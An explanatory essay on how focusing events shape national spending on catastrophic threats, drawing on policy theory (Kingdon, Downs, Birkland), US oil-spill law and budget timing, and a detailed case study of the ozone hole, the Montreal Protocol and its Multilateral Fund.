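# Focusing events and national spending on global catastrophic threats

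## How a sudden event can change a government budget

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that causes or visibly threatens harm and draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a government can know of a danger for years, have a workable plan for dealing with it, and still spend almost nothing on it until something goes wrong. Quite often, spending remains that low even after the event.

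For most dangers, waiting for a disaster before spending on protection is wasteful but survivable, as when a town builds a levee after a flood. Waiting is much harder to justify for a threat that could kill millions of people, so it matters a great deal whether a smaller shock, or just a scare, can get governments to spend first. Four events are reputed to have done this: the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the Soviet collapse in 1991, the comet impact on Jupiter in 1994 and the Chelyabinsk meteor of 2013. Whether they did depends partly on politics and partly, more than one might expect, on the budget calendar.

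### Problems, proposals and politics

The definition above comes from the American political scientist Thomas Birkland, whose *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The words "at the same moment" distinguish these events from slow trends such as soil erosion, where officials and specialists see the figures first and can decide how to present them. When a tanker hits a reef, everybody finds out from the evening news, and people outside government can press their demands before officials have settled on an account of what happened. Birkland calls events that fit the definition *potential* focusing events because some of them do not change the government's priorities.

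The usual explanation of why attention can fail to turn into policy goes back to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. Kingdon described three processes that run at the same time and mostly independently. Problems compete for attention, specialists (researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, analysts at interest groups) develop proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind, and politics shifts with elections and the national mood. He rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, commission some solutions and pick the best. In this account, policy changes a great deal only during short periods, called policy windows, when people are paying attention to the problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the officials in power have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it.

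Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can jump to a new problem overnight, while a serious proposal takes years to develop. It has to survive rounds of criticism about whether it would work, what it would cost and whether elected officials could accept it. If work starts on the day of the event, attention has usually gone by the time the proposal is ready, so someone has to have a proposal ready beforehand. A person who does this and uses an event to get the proposal adopted is called a policy entrepreneur. Most windows of opportunity, according to Cairney and Zahariadis, close before anyone manages to use them.

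Kingdon also doubted that an event can persuade people who had no prior concern about a problem. On a crowded agenda, an event works best when it confirms a problem "already in the back of people's minds". We can call this latent concern, meaning that experts or officials already worry about a threat before the event, but little or no money has been committed to addressing it.

It's hard to imagine evidence against Kingdon's framework, because one can always conclude that the three conditions lined up if a law passed and didn't if it failed. Cairney and Zahariadis raise this problem themselves, and Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, counts it among the framework's main weaknesses. The framework is probably more useful as a list of things to look for in a case (was there a proposal, who held it, who had been blocking it?) than as a way to forecast the next one.

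### What happens when the interest fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also very confident that the country can fix the problem soon. People gradually learn what the fix would cost and who would have to pay. They get discouraged, frightened, or bored, and around the same time a newer problem arrives. The old problem then gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

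Downs thought the cycle most likely where only a minority suffers from the problem, where the majority or a powerful group benefits from the arrangements behind it, and where the problem has no lasting excitement. Catastrophic threats fit the first and third conditions closely. Between events, for example, nobody is suffering from an asteroid and the public has nothing to watch.

The alarmed phase often leaves behind new agencies and programmes, which Downs expected to persist after interest faded, though with less funding than the problem required. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against the record of the US federal bureaucracy. They counted 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the government set up, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak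 decade. In the five areas where they compared the years before and after the peak, activity fell after the peak but was still on average 66 per cent higher than before it.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a shock will have lasting effects, but the 66 per cent figure calls for some caution. The five areas include defence and international affairs, which peaked in the 1940s, and the Cold War would have kept both active whatever the public felt. Organisations are also a rough proxy for spending. Peters and Hogwood deliberately avoided budgets because they change for many reasons unconnected with political interest, such as growth in the number of people entitled to a benefit. Anyone using budgets has to account for these other causes.

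### Two accidents with different results

Birkland compared Congress's attention to each hazard before and after disasters, and found that how far its agenda changed depended heavily on the hazard. According to Signé's summary of Birkland's 1998 follow-up article, an event has more effect when the public already cares about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to use the event.

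The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the clearest example among Birkland's cases of a sudden event leading to policy change. On 24 March 1989, the tanker spilled almost 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Almost seventeen months later, the United States enacted the Oil Pollution Act, ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress.

Walter Jones described those fourteen years in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989), written while the last bill was still pending. He chaired the House committee that had approved some version of the bill in every Congress since 1975. The bill would make the spiller liable and have the oil industry pay into a fund to cover the rest, and few people opposed that idea outright. The House passed it in five different Congresses, once by 288 votes to 11, and the Senate twice passed its own versions. The bill repeatedly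 failed, mainly because of disagreement over whether federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds.

Big oil spills continued. The Argo Merchant spilled about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket, Massachusetts, in the winter of 1976–77. The Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million off Brittany in 1978, and from June 1979 the Ixtoc I well leaked at least 125 million into the Bay of Campeche, off Mexico. The House passed an oil-spill bill in 1980, but by then Love Canal, a scandal over buried chemical waste in New York State, had drawn Congress towards hazardous waste, the kind of shift in attention that Downs described. Jones and his allies attached their oil provisions to the hazardous-waste bill, but the negotiators for the two chambers dropped them.

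The 1989 spill led to a law where one six times larger had not, surely in part because this time the oil fouled an American shore. But much of the obstruction had already gone. The Reagan administration, which had opposed the bill from 1981, came round in 1984, and in 1986 Congress enacted a tax to pay for the fund. Jones introduced the latest bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the tanker ran aground, according to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA. Later spills added to the pressure. Three more tankers and barges spilled oil in American waters on 23 and 24 June 1989, and the Mega Borg released 5.1 million gallons off Texas a year later, weeks before the final votes of 360–0 and 99–0. The House side gave way in the old dispute over the states' liability laws, and the act left those laws standing. Some kind of law might well have passed in the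 1990s anyway, but the spill seems to have made it very unattractive to keep blocking one.

Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, produced less. Birkland attributes this to harm that people could not see and to a politics of nuclear power that was already highly polarised. Little radiation escaped, so television had nothing like an oiled beach to show. Supporters of the industry could take the accident as proof that the containment worked, and opponents could take it as proof that the country had been lucky. In the oil dispute most people accepted the outline of a law and fought over a clause. In the nuclear dispute they disagreed about whether the industry should exist, and it's difficult to see what ready-made proposal the accident could have released. (The two accidents differ both in visible harm and in polarisation, so the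 comparison cannot tell us which mattered more.)

A bigger event does not reliably produce a bigger response. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 put more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, yet Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, found that Congress was struggling that August to agree on any response. The $1 billion limit on what the federal oil-spill fund could spend on a single incident stayed in place for another twelve years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Legislators had some justification for not acting, since BP and other companies paid the costs of about $67 billion directly.

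### From a request to a spent dollar

In the United States, government spending requires several separate decisions, so passing a law does not by itself provide money. A sudden event can lead to approval at one stage but not the next.

A headline about "new funding" may refer to any of several stages in the US budget process. The president sends Congress a budget request, or spending plan, each year. Congress may consider it but has no duty to adopt it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. An authorisation is a law that creates a programme or sets its goal; it may name a sum, but it provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a law that allows an agency to spend. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, then subdivides the money that Congress has given each agency. The agencies commit it by hiring people and signing contracts, and the Treasury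 pays the bills when they fall due. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* explains that this can be in a later year.

The process is also slow. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, and agencies start on their requests about eighteen months earlier. They normally send them to the budget office in September, thirteen months ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*. Suppose that a shock arrives in March 2027:

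| Date | Normal step | What the March 2027 shock can still change |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2026 | Agencies draft their requests for fiscal year 2028 | Nothing: it has not happened yet |
| February 2027 | The president sends Congress the 2028 request | Nothing, unless the president amends the request later |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Congress works on 2028 appropriations; agencies draft 2029 requests | Congress can add money for 2028 that nobody requested |
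| September 2027 | Agencies send in their 2029 requests | This is the first ordinary request that can respond to the shock |
| 1 October 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins | Any money that Congress added becomes available, if the bill has passed |
| February 2028 | The president sends Congress the 2029 request | The response appears in the president's budget |
| 1 October 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins | Agencies can start to spend what they requested |

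Under the ordinary budget process, the first money arrives a year and a half after the alarming event. If Downs is right, the public may well have lost interest by then.

Congress can provide money faster by passing a supplemental appropriation, which adds funds during the current year. It can also grant transfer authority, which lets agencies move money already appropriated for one purpose to another and has the political advantage of not raising total spending. But funding is often slowed when Congress has not finished its bills by 1 October and passes a continuing resolution, an interim measure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. These resolutions usually hold agencies near last year's level, which makes it harder to fund a programme that did not exist last year.

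The history of oil-spill law includes failures at almost every stage of funding. After the Torrey Canyon wreck of 1967 and the Santa Barbara blowout of 1969, Congress created a clean-up fund and authorised it at $35 million. According to Jones, the fund never held more than about $24 million, and three months after the Exxon Valdez spill it was down to $7.3 million. Congress approved a new tax in 1986, but collection could not begin until it passed a second law to define what the money was for, and Congress missed the first deadline. Another fund, for oil from the Alaskan pipeline, had grown to nearly $250 million by 1989 without paying out anything.

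Political scientists have adjusted Kingdon's theory to allow for some of this. Signé describes a version by Herweg and colleagues with two windows, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. Party numbers and vetoes matter more in the second. Budgets arguably need a third window that opens every year, because appropriations normally have to be renewed.

### Four tests for a claim that an event moved money

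With the calendar in mind, it is possible to say what would count as evidence. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Did the decision to spend come after the event?
2. Does a rival cause explain the decision as well or better?
3. How large was the new money against the earlier level?
4. For how many years did spending stay above the earlier level, after inflation?

A sudden event can cause a budget increase only if it comes before the decision to spend the money. People often get this wrong because they look at when the money arrived. An increase that appears in a president's request a few weeks after a shock almost certainly reflects choices made the previous autumn. The Exxon Valdez spill meets this condition because every floor vote on the 1989 bill came after it, although Jones had introduced the bill beforehand.

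It is hard to separate a disaster's effect on a budget from other causes, because a new president, a war or a cheaper technology can raise the budget in the same year. For example, Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that experts learned little new about the risk of terrorism from the September 11 attacks, yet the attacks pulled federal emergency management away from floods and hurricanes. The attacks sped up a decline in work on natural hazards that had already begun, since the Bush administration had cut Project Impact, the main federal programme for helping towns prepare, before September 2001.

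If a government raises spending on one hazard by cutting a related programme, the increase looks like a success but the country may be no safer overall. Percentage increases also mislead when earlier spending was close to zero, so dollar amounts should appear beside them. In the oil case, the industry tax took effect in January 1990 at 5 cents a barrel, almost four times the 1.3 cents that Congress had approved in 1986.

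The oil case does rather poorly on duration. The Congressional Research Service records that the tax expired at the end of 1994 and that Congress did not vote to restore it until 2005. It took effect again in 2006, when the fund fell to a low of $485 million. Prices had risen by about half since 1990, so the same 5 cents bought about a third less. The tax lapsed again for all of 2019, and once more on 31 December 2025, as the IRS, the US tax agency, has confirmed. The liability rules, which need no annual vote, stayed in force throughout. The fund also survived and held $9.6 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. This supports Downs's guess that institutions outlast attention, although the flow of new money was much less dependable.

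### How often events fail

None of these tests can measure how often a shock changes spending. People remember the ozone hole and the Chelyabinsk meteor because something followed them. A collection of such cases can show how an event changes a budget when it does, and perhaps what the successful cases had in common, but it can't give a success rate. Estimating that rate would require starting from all the events, including those that everyone has forgotten.

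In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used data on 10,976 floods, storms and other events to test whether countries that had suffered more, or more severe, disasters than usual in 2007–2011 went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk by 2015. They measured policy using progress reports under a United Nations agreement, in which each government rated itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. Of 85 countries, 63 reported improvement, but those hit harder by disasters did not improve more. The correlation was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, even after the researchers accounted for income, starting scores and type of hazard.

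This is the best available evidence against the assumption that governments learn from disasters to prepare, but it doesn't settle the question for budgets. Governments scored themselves, and the scores measured policy rather than spending. Counting hazards over several years may also obscure the effect of a single shocking event, which is the subject of focusing-event theory. The averages also hide large differences between countries. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had disasters that were similarly severe relative to their own histories, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed. Something other than the size of the shock made the difference, and Kingdon and Birkland would both look for it in what each country had ready beforehand.

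Nobody has a dataset of that kind for global catastrophic threats, and there are too few events to build one. The nearest substitute is to take each case where an event did change spending and look for earlier warnings and near-disasters that did not. In the oil case, these were the Amoco Cadiz and Ixtoc I spills.

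## The Antarctic ozone hole, from its discovery in 1985 to the present

When three British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, governments had known for eleven years that the chemicals responsible could damage the layer, and the United States had already banned some uses of them. Latent concern about a catastrophic threat has rarely been so high before a focusing event.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because they aren't flammable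 or poisonous and react with few other substances. Because they react so little, they don't break down in the lower atmosphere, and they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine isn't used up when it reacts with ozone, so it can react again. Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, gives an estimate that each chlorine atom can destroy 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

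American politicians acted on the hypothesis well before anyone could confirm it. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. By 1978 the EPA had banned CFCs from inessential spray cans, products worth $3 billion, according to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), a history of the Reagan administration's part in the ozone talks. The American market was so large that the ban caused world emissions to level off for a few years. Then concern faded, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. CFC use in other products kept growing, and the European Community, by now the largest producer, ignored United Nations requests in 1980 and 1981 to set limits.

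Supporters of controls kept developing a proposal anyway. In 1983 Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group to press for cuts, and the United States joined them late that year. At a negotiating session in January 1985, the American delegates described a new Harvard theory that the ozone layer would collapse once chlorine passed a certain threshold. The European negotiators called this "alarmist". In March, delegates from 43 countries met in Vienna and completed a convention that provided for research and monitoring but named no chemical to control. They also passed an American resolution that reopened talks, aiming for a binding agreement in 1987.

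All of this came before the hole was public knowledge, so the hole cannot explain why governments were negotiating in 1987, and can at most explain what they agreed to. Popular accounts sometimes get the order wrong. For example, *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, lists the American aerosol ban among the national responses to the hole's discovery.

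### What the British team found

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, of the British Antarctic Survey, had a long series of measurements of total ozone above two British stations, Halley Bay and Argentine Islands. In September and October, early spring in Antarctica, ozone at Halley Bay had fallen to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level, with most of the decline since about 1979. The "hole" was a thinning of the ozone layer over an area the size of a continent, and the layer recovered later each spring as warmer air arrived. The journalist Pamela Zurer reported in a trade magazine for chemists that October 1985 was the worst month yet, with about half the ozone of a decade earlier (Zurer (1987), in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*).

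It seems clear that NASA, the US space agency, used satellite data to confirm and map the hole after the British paper came out. According to a well-known story, NASA had the evidence first and threw it away. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that satellite computers had automatically rejected readings that were far below predictions (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Burgess says that NASA detected the drops as early as 1976 and discarded them as instrument error. The two accounts differ, and Burgess's is hard to reconcile with a decline that began around 1979, so neither deserves much weight.

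No model had predicted the ozone hole. Models of the time showed slow losses across the whole globe, and none for at least twenty years if emissions stayed constant. They treated the stratosphere purely as a mixture of gases. In such a mixture, most chlorine soon ends up in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which chemists call reservoirs. These reservoirs should have held nearly all the chlorine at altitudes of 12 to 20 kilometres, where Antarctic ozone was disappearing.

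The models left out reactions on solid surfaces. In winter a ring of wind cuts off the air above Antarctica, which gets cold enough (below about −80 °C) for clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the two reservoirs can react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

The clouds also take up nitric acid (HNO₃), and with it the nitrogen that would otherwise lock the chlorine away again. When the sun returns at the end of winter, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into single atoms, and these can destroy ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

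1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, which happens twice
2. ClO + ClO → (ClO)₂
3. (ClO)₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

This cycle converts two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen and releases both chlorine atoms, which can then react again. Chemists had proposed four such cycles by 1987. All of them produce chlorine monoxide (ClO) while destroying ozone, so NOAA's *Science Introduction*, an extract from the plan for the 1987 research flights, gave high priority to measuring ClO.

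A mechanism like this can have no visible effect for decades and then a large one. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2, without any detectable effect on ozone. Past that point the spring collapse began. This closely resembled the threshold theory that European negotiators had dismissed four months before the British paper appeared.

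### The first money: two expeditions

In 1985 the surface reactions were only one of several possible explanations, so the first public money paid for research into the cause. The National Ozone Expedition worked at McMurdo, the American base in Antarctica, from late August to early November 1986. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States, organised it. NASA, NOAA and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, co-sponsored it.

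The team, led by Susan Solomon of NOAA, arrived with three theories to test. One was that a peak in solar activity in 1979 had produced extra nitrogen compounds, which can also destroy ozone. If so, the damage should have been greatest near the top of the stratosphere. The researchers ruled this theory out, at least for Antarctica, after they found the lowest levels of nitrogen dioxide they had seen anywhere and 33 balloon flights confirmed that the ozone loss was much lower down.

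The second theory was that weather patterns had changed so that ozone-poor air now rose into the Antarctic stratosphere each spring, displacing the ozone rather than destroying it. Balloon measurements showed fine particles sinking, which counted against this, but the theory's defenders replied that such particles sink relative to the air anyway. Their better argument was that ozone had also declined as far north as 45° south, where it is too warm for polar clouds.

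The measurements best supported the chlorine theory. A group from Stony Brook, in New York, measured chlorine monoxide at between 0.5 and 2 parts per billion, at least fifty times its usual level at that height over North America. Solomon's group detected chlorine dioxide, a by-product that nobody had observed in the atmosphere before. But the Stony Brook group then had to revise its figures for another gas, nitrous oxide, and critics began to doubt its chlorine figures too. All the instruments had also been in one place, pointed upward. Zurer reports that supporters of the rival theories were shouting at each other at a NASA meeting in June 1987.

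Settling the question required measurements from inside the hole. From 17 August 1987, NASA ran the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment out of Punta Arenas, at the southern end of Chile. The ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, could reach 20 kilometres, where the loss was greatest, while a converted DC-8 airliner measured from below. Zurer put the cost at about $10 million, excluding instrument development. In *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*, Tuck (2017), the mission's project scientist, recalls total funding of about $15 million. It came from NASA, NOAA, the NSF, universities, the British and European weather services and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, so some of the money was private or from outside the United States. The instruments may account for the difference between the two figures.

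These expeditions meet the first of the four tests for whether an event changed spending, since they came after the discovery and had no other purpose. The funding also came quickly. The 1986 team was in Antarctica about fifteen months after the British paper, too soon to have been funded by an ordinary budget request drafted in response, so agencies probably paid for it largely with money they already had. They could do this because so much of the equipment and expertise already existed. About 150 scientists had been working on an international assessment of the ozone layer since 1984, and the ER-2 had flown a research mission from Darwin, Australia, early in 1987. Tuck recalls that it needed only two more instruments to study the ozone hole, one for chlorine monoxide and one for a gas that would trace the movement of air.

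The amounts were small, however, and at least one government may have cut its funding. Benedick says that Britain, which opposed strong controls on CFCs, stopped financing the Antarctic team that had found the hole, and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the money. He calls Britain's motive political but offers no evidence, and he had spent years negotiating against the British. The American research effort continued, with further polar missions up to 2000.

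### How the flights identified the cause

On 23 August 1987, the ER-2 flew south and recorded a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide beyond 65° south, while ozone stayed flat. When it made a similar flight on 16 September, ozone in that region had fallen steeply and was now low almost exactly where chlorine monoxide was high. NOAA's *Research Overview* describes the second flight as some of the most compelling evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone loss.

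The second flight alone would have left some doubt. Air inside the ring of polar winds differs from air outside it in many ways, so a plane crossing the boundary might measure a rise in one gas and a fall in another even if neither affected the other. The August flight makes that explanation very hard to defend, because the chlorine monoxide was already there while the ozone was still intact. Once sunlight returned, ozone disappeared where the chlorine monoxide was, at a rate that Tuck gives as a few per cent a day. There is no reason to expect a change in winds to produce that sequence.

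### Did the hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

On 16 September 1987, the same day as the decisive flight, governments in Montreal signed a treaty to freeze CFC production and consumption and then cut them to half of their 1986 levels by 1999. It also covered halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Benedick, who negotiated the treaty, disagrees with the many people who take it as proof that the hole shocked the world into action. He says most scientists then considered the hole an anomaly because it didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes. He also says the expedition announced its preliminary results about two weeks after the signing.

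The dates support him on the expedition. Its results can hardly have affected the treaty's text, although Tuck writes that they had "an immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. When the flights began, NASA's programme scientist, Robert Watson, hoped to have an agreed statement by the end of September. News of high chlorine readings could have reached Montreal informally, but governments had been arguing over the main terms, a cut of 20 per cent followed by another 30, since at least June.

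Benedick's claim that most experts expected a natural explanation is less well supported. The question was open, but Zurer wrote a month before the signing that many scientists thought the 1986 data strongly supported the case against CFCs. Benedick also has a stake in playing down the hole's influence, since a treaty based on theory alone is a greater diplomatic achievement than one that follows an alarming discovery. Militello also calls the hole's effect on the talks negligible, but relies partly on Benedick's book, so the two accounts are not really independent.

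*Ozone Discourses* (1994), by the political scientist Karen Litfin, gives the hole a larger role. It argues that the hole changed how people talked about the risk and made precaution sound reasonable, even though negotiators formally set it aside. The timing is consistent with this. In January 1985 the European Community could dismiss a threshold collapse as alarmist. By September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of about 500 American companies formed to fight regulation, accepted international controls. That November the State Department proposed a freeze followed by cuts that could eventually reach 90 per cent. The hole was the most dramatic event of those twenty-two months, but the international scientific assessment came out in the same period, and CFC production was rising again. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against an influence that worked through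 tone and assumptions.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Peter Haas (1992) credits the controls on CFCs to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who supplied governments and companies with information and helped to write their policies. Drawing on more than thirty-five interviews and on UN and State Department files, he argues that the network's greatest success was to influence the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. This account fits the full chronology best, because the network was active before the hole was discovered, during the negotiations and afterwards. It explains the timing of the controls less well, because many of the same people had failed to get controls adopted in 1985. The hole could also have mattered on this account, since a policy entrepreneur would want a striking discovery to point to.

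Other accounts stress American costs and benefits. In 1987 Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and other officials tried to weaken the US position, and some opponents suggested that hats and sunglasses would solve the problem. The President's Council of Economic Advisers compared the cost of controls with the cost of the skin cancers they would prevent. Militello says this analysis strengthened support for the treaty, and Reagan sided with the negotiators. The analysis came too late to explain the position the State Department had taken the previous November, though it may well have helped that position survive. It also doesn't explain why Europe, which had to give up more, agreed to the treaty. American companies had another reason to want a treaty, because without one the 1977 law would probably have forced the EPA to regulate them but not their European competitors.

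The hole probably made the agreement somewhat stronger and raised the embarrassment of failing to reach one, but negotiations were already under way and had a deadline. It made little difference to public budgets because the 1987 treaty limited what companies could make and sell, and involved almost no public money.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and the end of CFCs

The larger commitments followed the report of the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA and NOAA released at a joint press conference in March 1988. The panel had reviewed all the earlier measurements from the air and the ground, along with those from Punta Arenas, and attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons. It also found that between 1969 and 1986 ozone had declined by small but significant amounts over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, where most voters and taxpayers lived.

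The findings also showed that the new treaty was too weak. Chlorine in the stratosphere stood at about three parts per billion and was rising. Stabilising it would have made the hole permanent. Closing the hole required cutting chlorine to about two parts per billion, the level of the early 1970s, and the treaty's 50 per cent cut in CFCs was too small to achieve that. DuPont called for a complete phase-out and committed itself to one, but did not close its last CFC plant until 1999. According to newspaper reports cited by Haas, the head of the EPA asked for a total ban in September 1988, the twelve countries of the European Community agreed to one in March 1989, and 93 countries did so in London in June 1990.

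The hole seems to have caused this indirectly. Its discovery led to the expeditions, which supplied the proof about chlorine that gave the panel much of its authority. But the panel would have found the northern losses even if there had been no Antarctic hole, and those losses gave rich countries a reason of their own to act.

### Paying poorer countries to join

A ban on CFCs in rich countries would achieve little if China and India built up their own CFC industries. Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and could reasonably ask why they should pay for more expensive refrigerators. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The London meeting of 1990 therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay into to help poorer ones meet their obligations. It covers what the treaty calls incremental costs,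 the extra expense of doing without the banned chemicals, such as converting a factory. The UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* includes an official list of qualifying categories.

The United States nearly blocked the fund in May 1990, when the Bush administration said that it would not support new money for a separate fund and that the World Bank could manage with its existing resources. Officials feared that the fund would set a precedent for far larger payments over climate change. Congress, allied governments and American chemical companies all objected. In mid-June, about two weeks before the London meeting, the White House dropped its opposition, on condition that the agreement say it set no precedent.

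Nothing new had happened in Antarctica in those few weeks, and the discovery of the hole was by then five years old. Diplomatic pressure and a fixed date explain the reversal much better than public alarm does.

The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, rising to as much as $240 million if China and India joined. The American share was a quarter, or between $13 million and $20 million a year, so each year's payment was roughly the cost of the Punta Arenas flights. The United States had pledged the money in London, but Congress had to appropriate it each year.

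Contributions then rose well above that level. *International Environment*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, put the American contribution at about $39 million a year for 1997 to 1999, or about 25 per cent of the total, which implies about $156 million a year from all contributors. In 2017, rich countries promised $540 million over three years. The first Trump administration, despite its hostility to most environmental treaties, was set to pay $37 million, according to Climate Home News' *Cleaner coolants fund gets $540m*. That figure is presumably for a single year, as it is about a fifth of the annual total.

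The pandemic delayed the next agreement until July 2022, halfway through the period it covered. The budget was again $540 million, of which $475 million was new money, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022). For 2024 to 2026, governments agreed on $965 million, a record according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024).

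| Years | Budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $160 million, or up to $240 million with China and India | $53–80 million |
| 1997–1999 | About $470 million, estimated from the US share | About $156 million |
| 2018–2020 | $540 million | $180 million |
| 2021–2023 | $540 million, of which $475 million new | $180 million |
| 2024–2026 | $965 million | $322 million |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million, of which $360 million new | $232 million |

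The last row dates from November 2026, when governments met in Kigali, Rwanda. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that a technical panel had estimated the funding need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, describes the sum as adequate, though it is 41 to 57 per cent of the panel's estimate. Developing countries can spend the carried-over money like any other, but new contributions will fall to $120 million a year.

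The fund has still lasted impressively long. Governments have renewed it for thirty-five years, through several changes of party in Washington, while the oil-spill tax of 1990 lapsed repeatedly. One likely reason is that renewal comes every three years at a meeting where poorer countries can make their cooperation depend on the money. The fund's growth is more modest after inflation, though. American prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so even the record budget of 2024 to 2026 was worth about as much per year as contributions in the late 1990s. The new contributions for 2027 to 2029 are worth less than half as much.

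The purpose of the money has changed too. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty, also in Kigali, to reduce them. The record 2023 budget set aside a significant part for limiting warming, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). That part should not be credited to the discovery of the ozone hole, which helped to create an institution that governments later used to limit warming as well.

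### What industry paid

Most of the cost of saving the ozone layer fell outside government budgets. When the talks began, CFCs and halons supported billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs. Companies in rich countries, where the Multilateral Fund pays nothing towards conversions, had to find substitutes and adapt their factories largely at their own expense, and presumably passed some of this on to customers.

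Replacing CFCs cost less than the industry had feared. Four months after the signing in Montreal, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. AT&T, which had cleaned electronic circuit boards with a CFC, worked with a small Florida company on a replacement made from citrus fruit. Benedick argues that a guaranteed decline in the CFC market made such research profitable for the first time. He was defending a treaty he had helped negotiate, but the rate at which companies gave up the chemicals supports his argument. According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

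When legislators restrict a product, they can make companies bear the cost instead of funding it from the budget, and the restriction stays in force until it is repealed. Protection against asteroids depends much more on appropriations because there is no manufacturer to regulate. The ozone case therefore strongly supports the idea that governments can act on a distant danger, but it is much weaker evidence that a shock will persuade them to spend money.

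### Who is still watching the ozone layer

Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. IISD cites forecasts that the layer will recover over most of the northern hemisphere in the 2030s, over the southern mid-latitudes in the 2050s and over Antarctica later this century. Monitoring has to continue until then, both to check that the recovery is real and to catch anyone who breaks the rules. At Kigali in 2026, governments discussed a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger amount inferred from the gas's concentration in the air. Only atmospheric measurements could have exposed that gap. Governments also considered new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

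In the United States, NASA studies the stratosphere from satellites and aircraft, and NOAA launches balloons at the South Pole and flies ozone sensors on its weather satellites. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.02 billion for NASA's Earth Science Division in fiscal year 2027. That is $1.13 billion, or 52.6 per cent, less than Congress had provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The request would cut NASA's total budget by 23 per cent.

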